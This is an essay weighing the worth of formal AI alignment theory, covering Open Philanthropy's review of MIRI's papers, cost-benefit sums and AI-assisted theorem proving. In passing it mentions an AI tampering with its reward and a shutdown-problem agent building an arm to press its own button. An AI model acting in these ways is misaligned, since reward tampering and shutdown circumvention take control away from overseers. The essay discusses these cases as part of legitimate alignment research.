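A wrong model can lead to a better one and still be a poor use of its makers' time. Whether it is depends on what they would have done instead, which historians can rarely find out and funders have to guess. In 2016, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much money to give MIRI, and it made an unusual effort to assess the value of MIRI's formal work.

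### Twelve reviewers

MIRI picked five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour work by newer staff, to see what one more hire might contribute. Eight outsiders, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, took part in the review along with four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei). Open Philanthropy published reviews of three of the papers without saying who wrote which review, and Soares replied to them point by point.

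The best received of the three came from Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, who got a proof-checking program called HOL to reason about a copy of its own logic. The outside reviewer thought that few computer scientists could have done this. The work was supposed to help with AI systems that rewrite themselves, but Fallenstein and Kumar hadn't tried it on an example of one. The reviewer warned that the approach might fail at scale in ways nobody could yet predict. Soares agreed, and added that the follow-up project was going slowly because HOL needed work.

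The other two papers describe partial methods for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, which led to logical induction. One outside reviewer thought MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities", and couldn't get excited about the problems they had chosen. Another wanted to see natural examples where the new method did better than older ones. Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness.

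One of the advisers had a more basic doubt, and thought the first method's definition measured a reasoner's strength but was a poor measure of its safety. The method guarantees that the reasoner will eventually notice certain patterns, given unlimited computing time. A reasoner could satisfy this and still, on any real computer, be certain of things it hadn't proved, as long as it would correct itself with more time. It could also miss a pattern and still be safe, if it knew how unsure to be.

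The same adviser described work that looked like a better use of effort. Q-learning, a popular way to train AI systems by reward, makes them too optimistic. Suppose three moves are all worth 0, and the system's estimate of each is equally likely to be 1 too high or 1 too low. At least one estimate is too high 7 times in 8, so the best-looking move seems to be worth 7/8 − 1/8 = 0.75 on average. Double Q-learning keeps two sets of estimates, chooses the move with one and reads its value from the other, which brings the average back to 0. Researchers had already used it to improve real systems. Soares agreed that such problems were a good focus, but he expected machine learning researchers to work on them anyway, so he thought MIRI could add more by working on problems they would ignore.

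### An error in a proof

An outside reviewer of the second method's paper couldn't confirm its main theorem. One step took a bound that holds for any fixed number and applied it to a number that depends on chance. The probability that a die shows *n* is 1/6 for every fixed *n* from 1 to 6, but if *n* is whatever the die shows, the probability is 1. The reviewer suggested a fix for this step and suspected that considerable effort would repair the whole proof. Soares, who had written before the reviews that serious technical flaws would surprise him, called the proof "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor, one of the paper's authors, posted clarifications of two other steps.

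The reviewer also made a complaint that Soares could answer. The paper is about forecasting questions whose answers may arrive very late, and the reviewer asked why it didn't use the standard method of trusting forecasters according to their records. Soares replied that the paper contains a case designed to defeat that method, in which a long run of questions depends on a single coin toss. A forecaster who always says "heads" can then build an impressive record from one lucky toss. The exchange suggests that a specialist can read a paper closely enough to find a hole in the proof and still miss the reason for the paper's design.

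### The verdict and its value as evidence

Open Philanthropy concluded most of the work was "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Its advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor, and thought a supervised student would do substantially better. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems all use deep learning, so that case now matters most.

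Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, but instead made a one-time grant of $500,000. Even that was partly a reward for other things, such as MIRI's early work on explaining the alignment problem and the time its staff had spent on the review.

MIRI had predicted a lukewarm response. For one paper, Soares put a 20% chance on "good" reviews from outsiders and 60% on "meh", and for the other he put 8% on "good" and 57% on "meh". MIRI also said that this response was likely whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, the response is weak evidence of whether it had. Suppose, with invented numbers, that reviewers give lukewarm reviews to good work 60% of the time and to bad work 70% of the time. A funder who started at 50% that the work was good should drop only to about 46% after a lukewarm review. But researchers whose work is worthless could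 make the same defence, and the funder would have no way to tell the difference.

The advisers had discussed the work with MIRI at length, so their doubts about its relevance are harder to discount. But Christiano, who had thought about these questions the longest, tended to be the most optimistic of them.

The review was also badly suited to judging wrong models. Outside reviewers read the two papers on probability separately, but the papers' value lay in the discovery that their methods didn't fit together. Logical induction, the theory that came out of that discovery, fared better. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017) explains a much larger grant of $3.75 million over three years, made largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had written a very positive review of logical induction. Its advisers' arguments still mostly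 left Open Philanthropy sceptical of MIRI's research, but it had come to think that the research had a small but real chance of being extremely valuable. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records another $2,652,500 over two years.

Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, quantified his doubts about MIRI's case in 2017, after spending more than 100 hours trying to understand it. He thought that a highly mature theory of ideal agents, considered alone, would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI. He lowered this to 10% because other research, especially on training AI to reason in ways that people approve of, might make the theory unnecessary. He knew of no case in which a complete theory of this kind had helped anyone predict or fix a fault in a real AI system.

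Few AI researchers had taken up the theory, which Dewey also counted against it. But he noticed a problem with this argument, because few philosophers had taken up MIRI's work on decision theory either, and he was fairly sure that work was a significant step forward in philosophy. He wanted MIRI to continue at about its existing size, since hardly anyone else would do the work if it stopped.

Soares answered with an example from programming. In the early 1970s, the designers of the language C chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. This looked minor, but it has been a major source of security holes ever since. He feared that early choices in the design of AI could be just as hard to undo. This is a good reason to worry about foundations, but it doesn't show that mathematical theory is the way to get them right, since a careful engineer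 could have spotted the danger in C without any theorems.

### What the work would have to achieve

Part of the difficulty in judging the price was that defenders of the work disagreed about what it was for. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, separated four arguments for it:

- **Incidental utility.** The work teaches people something useful about AI safety, whether or not other research would teach them more.
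- **Deconfusion.** People can't align advanced AI while they are so confused about what agents are. Even an imprecise theory might clear up enough of the confusion.
- **Precise specification.** A precise theory would let people build at least one safe AI whose reasoning they understand.
- **Prediction.** A precise theory would let people predict roughly what *any* AI will do, including one that came out of a training process nobody understands.

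The first argument is the easiest to defend but doesn't help a funder, because it doesn't compare the work with anything else. Defenders of the other three usually add that alignment is impossible without the work. If they are right, its cost hardly matters, but it matters a great deal if another approach might also succeed.

The last two arguments also differ in how much a theory must achieve. A theory for building one safe AI is only useful if developers are willing to use it. Companies that train neural networks and sell them are not building AI that way, so a theory would have to predict what their systems will do, which is much harder. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who promised such a theory, though critics often attacked MIRI as if it had. John Wentworth, who doesn't work at MIRI, did say he was aiming for one.

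The researcher Rohin Shah objected to MIRI's research because he expected its theories to stay too imprecise for anyone to build several further layers of reasoning on them. Christiano expected the details of good reasoning to be messy. Wei Dai said he stopped his own work on decision theory partly because he worried that the research might speed up AI itself more than it helped with safety, a possible harm that budgets don't include.

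Manheim defended mathematical safety work more directly in 2023. He argued that many machine learning researchers were studying problems theorists had identified years earlier, and that methods good enough for roughly human-level AI might fail for far more intelligent systems. He also thought the work took little away from other research, because money was no longer the main constraint on making language models safe and the people who would be good at the mathematics weren't equally good at machine learning.

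His first point is weaker than his point about people because it overstates the contribution of formal work. Theorists identified several of those problems in prose. Omohundro made his conjecture about power more than a decade before Turner proved his theorems, and Dai needed only a day to see that AIXI might tamper with its reward.

### MIRI's own verdict

In 2017 MIRI began a different set of projects that involved much more engineering. In December 2020 Soares described this push as having "largely failed", though people sometimes say MIRI declared its mathematics a failure. By 2022 he and Yudkowsky were discouraged about all their past research on alignment. Rob Bensinger explained that they thought MIRI's work had produced useful results, and was still producing some, but too slowly to matter before advanced AI arrived. In 2023 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research,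 mainly in the hope of an international agreement to halt progress toward AI more intelligent than people.

MIRI still did some research, and others continued agent foundations work elsewhere. Abram Demski left MIRI in 2024 to look for other funding, and in January 2026 Alex Altair was still organizing talks by research fellows in the field.

Soares and Yudkowsky had strong reasons to want the work to succeed, so their discouragement is good evidence that it was too slow. It is weaker evidence about whether anyone learned anything from the wrong models, because a project can pass all three tests applied to the earlier cases and still finish too late.

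### A sum with invented numbers

A simple calculation makes the trade-off clearer, although every number in it is invented. Suppose a formal project takes ten researcher-years and has a 10% chance of producing a model that saves other researchers sixty years of work. The expected saving is

$$0.1 \times 60 = 6$$

The project's expected benefit is six researcher-years, but it requires ten. If it required only four, it would be worth doing, with an expected net gain of two researcher-years.

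The project breaks even when its chance of success equals the effort it takes divided by the effort it could save. That is about 17% if it takes ten years and 7% if it takes four. Nobody can estimate such chances accurately enough to tell 7% from 17%, so a change in how long the project takes can matter more than an argument about the odds. Dewey's 10% isn't an estimate of the project's overall chance of success, because it assumes that the theory has already matured. He would have to multiply it by the chance of that happening.

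The sum also gives every researcher-year the same value. If the same people could save others a year and a half for each year they spent on something like double Q-learning, their ten years on the project would displace work worth fifteen. Manheim's point about people has the opposite effect. Mathematicians who would be only half as useful in a machine learning laboratory give up five years of useful work instead of ten, so their project has a net gain of one year.

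Several other things are missing from it.

Researchers learn skills from a failed project that they can use later. Turner moved from theorems about power to experiments on what trained networks pursue. When MIRI changed its strategy in 2023, a colleague who disagreed suggested that MIRI use its experience in agent foundations to develop frameworks for safety standards. If a ten-year project leaves people with skills worth two years of work, it should count as eight years of effort. But people who spend ten years on experiments learn skills too, so only the difference in the value of those skills should be subtracted.

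A formal model can't save work if it arrives after the systems it was meant for are running. If there is an even chance of that, the expected saving falls from six years to three, and even the four-year version takes more work than it is expected to save. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) recommends considering each arrival date for advanced AI separately, and weighting it by both its probability and how much good the work would do. A project that would be useless if advanced AI arrives in three years may still be worthwhile if it would help a lot should AI arrive in fifteen.

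A bad model can also waste the time of people who had no part in making it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that five other researchers spend two years each on a mistaken framework. That adds an expected two researcher-years, which cancels the whole gain from choosing the project that takes less work. McLean's complaint about the Basic Security Theorem and Turner's regret about his own theorems suggest that this loss is real, but nobody has measured it. It may also grow as models become easier to produce, because researchers will have more of them to consider.

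### Unfinished work for AI to finish

The deadline matters less if people don't have to finish the work themselves. Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, pointed out that AI systems may soon do much of the research on alignment, and that somebody will have to tell them what to work on. People could give them a half-finished theory to continue. Without one, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgment about which questions matter. Nesov therefore thought it reasonable to pursue ideas that would take people decades to make practical. He was thinking especially of agent foundations and decision theory.

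A researcher who expects people to do the first few years of work on a project and machines to do the rest should spend less time polishing theorems and more time explaining what the theory is for.

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter, agreed that a half-finished paper is probably better than nothing, but thought short timelines make such work about ten times less useful. That would cut the expected saving in the calculation from 6 to 0.6. He pointed out that deep theory takes time away from monitoring existing systems and from policy. He also suspected that theorists liked the argument because it let them carry on as before. If the theory was fundamentally flawed, he added, handing it to AI researchers might entrench bad ideas.

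This last objection is the most serious. An AI that is good at mathematics would quickly discover that a theory is inconsistent, but if the theory is consistent and about the wrong thing, the AI could prove thousands of theorems without finding any reason to stop. Nesov's argument works best for theories whose authors have written down what would count as failure.

Commenters also disagreed about who would be able to delegate the work to AI. Nikola Jurkovic expected AI companies to decide what their systems work on, so it would be important for theorists to convince the companies' leaders. Wentworth replied that no company stays ahead for long and that anyone can buy access to nearly the best models. Lucas Teixeira thought the companies would keep most of their computing power for themselves. By late 2026 there was some evidence against Wentworth's view, since one of the refutations of the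 Exponential Time Hypothesis came from a Claude model that Anthropic had not released.

Another commenter objected that people would be relying on an AI whose own alignment was in doubt. This is less of a problem in mathematics than in most other research, because a separate, much simpler program can check each step of a formal proof. People can then use the proof without trusting the AI that produced it.

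### A contradiction that a machine found

Automatic theorem provers were finding hidden faults in philosophical arguments well before today's language models existed. In 1970 the logician Kurt Gödel wrote a proof that God exists, based on axioms about "positive" properties. In 2013 Christoph Benzmüller and Bruno Woltzenlogel Paleo gave these axioms to a prover called LEO-II, which showed that the axioms contradict one another.

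The fault is in Gödel's definition of an essence. He called a property an essence of a thing if having that property guarantees having every other property the thing has. He forgot to require that the thing itself have the property. The contradiction follows in a few steps:

1. Take the property of being different from oneself. Nothing can have it, so it is trivially true that whatever has it has every other property too. By Gödel's definition, it is therefore an essence of everything.
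2. Gödel said that a thing exists necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has that essence.
3. His axioms imply that a thing that exists necessarily is at least possible.
4. If there were such a thing, something would have to be different from itself.

The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument, from the 1970s, includes the missing requirement and is consistent. But for about forty years, nobody seems to have noticed that Gödel's version was inconsistent. The prover found the contradiction automatically, though Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo needed considerable time to understand it.

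This is a good example of a formal model that was wrong in a useful way, and of a machine finding the error with little human effort. The derivation exposed a specific mistake, and a better version needed only one extra clause. It is also the most favourable kind of case, because an inconsistency can be established without looking at the world. The prover couldn't establish whether Gödel's "positive" properties have anything to do with God, and a proof that Scott's axioms are consistent doesn't make them true.

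### What happens when proofs are cheap

Until recently, getting a computer to check a proof took an enormous amount of work. In *Autoformalization and the future of math and science*, Shafto, who manages a programme on AI and mathematics at the US defence research agency DARPA, describes a theorem that took 39 definitions and lemmas to formalize, although the whole paper it came from contained only 19, because human authors leave out whatever they expect readers to fill in. Shafto admired a volunteer effort to formalize a recent proof but thought that doing the same for the rest of mathematics would be far too expensive. In 2025, software began to do much of the formalization, with people checking and correcting its work.

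By the autumn of 2026, AI systems were producing major new theorems with computer-checked proofs, including a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This should make errors in proofs, a familiar problem for alignment theorists, much easier to deal with. A proof checker would have rejected the first proof of the main theorem about prover-estimator debate, as well as the faulty step that MIRI's reviewer found in 2016.

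How much time AI could save by doing the proofs depends on how long the proofs take. If they take six of the ten years in the invented project, and AI reduces that to almost nothing, the project takes about four years and becomes worthwhile. If they take only two, the project still takes about eight years and is still not worthwhile. Altair's experience suggests that proofs may be the smaller part of the work, since he said even more work is discarded before it produces a theorem than after.

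*Theory uplift differentially benefits safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the optimistic case. It predicts that by early 2027 an AI model will be more efficient than almost any expert at proving well-specified mathematical statements, and results since then make this look likely. The post expects AI to automate AI research more slowly, leaving a period in which people could prove things about AI systems faster than the systems improved. It argues that safety would benefit more than capabilities, because developers can make AI more capable by trial and error, while a safety measure may have to work the first time. The post estimates, with an AI model's help, that the few organizations preparing for this had received only $105 million to $145 million in total.

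Some replies challenged the claim that safety would benefit more. One commenter pointed out that a full theory of how neural networks learn might also lead to faster ways of training them. The more common objection was that alignment research isn't held back by a lack of proofs. A commenter argued that the hard part is turning a philosophical or scientific problem into a mathematical one, and that there are basically no well-defined mathematical problems whose solutions would help much with advanced AI.

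The author replied that people can test a definition by working out its consequences, and will try many more definitions once working out the consequences takes minutes. The author agreed that some questions, such as whether different minds would converge on the same morality, are still too vague for this. Others, such as how to break a neural network down into understandable parts, are closer to ready.

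The earlier cases give each side some support. People were wrong to take for granted the answer to whether the simplest way to embed AIXI in its world fails. The question was well posed, so a good theorem prover might have exposed the mistake much sooner. It might also have settled whether more swaps mean a stronger tendency toward power, which Turner's main theorem left open. But proving theorems alone would not have shown Turner that he was wrong to treat reward as what a trained agent wants.

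### What AI contributes to the definitions

Reports from people who do this kind of research are less encouraging than the mathematical results, though they go out of date quickly. In 2026 one agent foundations researcher wrote that he and a colleague tried to hand problems to language models almost every day they worked together. He found the models most useful as an improved search engine for known facts, and they could sometimes combine a few of those facts into a technically dense proof. They also made the pair's programming dramatically faster. He found them almost always useless on anything new, because they produced relevant-sounding words that didn't make sense together. Asked about the latest models, he said it was too early to judge.

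His description no longer fits theorem proving in general, because an AI that refutes a central hypothesis of computer science is doing more than finding known facts. But the Exponential Time Hypothesis was an exact statement, studied since 1999, and everyone agreed on what would refute it. No comparable result shows an AI choosing a definition of agency or corrigibility that researchers then found to be right.

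AI systems can produce candidates. In the discussion under *Mathematicians are Feeling the Doom*, a 2026 post about mathematicians who fear for their jobs, a mathematician writing a survey of AI safety for colleagues said that Claude and GPT had generated more than 100 pages of open problems for it, in eight research areas. If many good mathematicians are looking for something new to do, they also give up less than they used to by spending their time on formal work.

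But other participants thought that many existing problems in agent foundations were either ill-defined or too hard, and a working mathematician who had tried some of them agreed. One example was what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. An agent faces this question whenever it considers what would happen if its own program gave an output that it doesn't actually give. Nobody has agreed on what properties a good answer should have, so nobody can tell a prover what to prove. A hundred pages of new problems won't help with this unless somebody can work out which ones are about alignment.

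### What a checker leaves unchecked

Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Solvers to Research*, a survey of AI-driven mathematics, that a checked proof doesn't by itself establish that the formal statement captures the problem people had in mind. Shafto puts "Is the formalization the same?" first among the challenges for automatic formalization. He suggests deriving consequences from the formal version and comparing them with those mathematicians have stated informally.

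That is easier in mathematics, because mathematicians have already stated many of the consequences they expect. Shafto considers behavioural science a poor fit for formalization at present, because its theories are so limited that it isn't clear what to formalize. Research on the goals of AI systems is closer to behavioural science than to number theory in this respect.

The shutdown problem shows which parts of formal work AI would speed up. In 2015 a checker would have accepted both the theorem about the agent's indifference and the calculation in which the agent builds an arm to press its own button. Today an AI could probably produce both in a few minutes, along with a long list of other things the agent might do. Somebody would still have to read the list and recognize that the arm is a failure, because it counts as a success under the equation.
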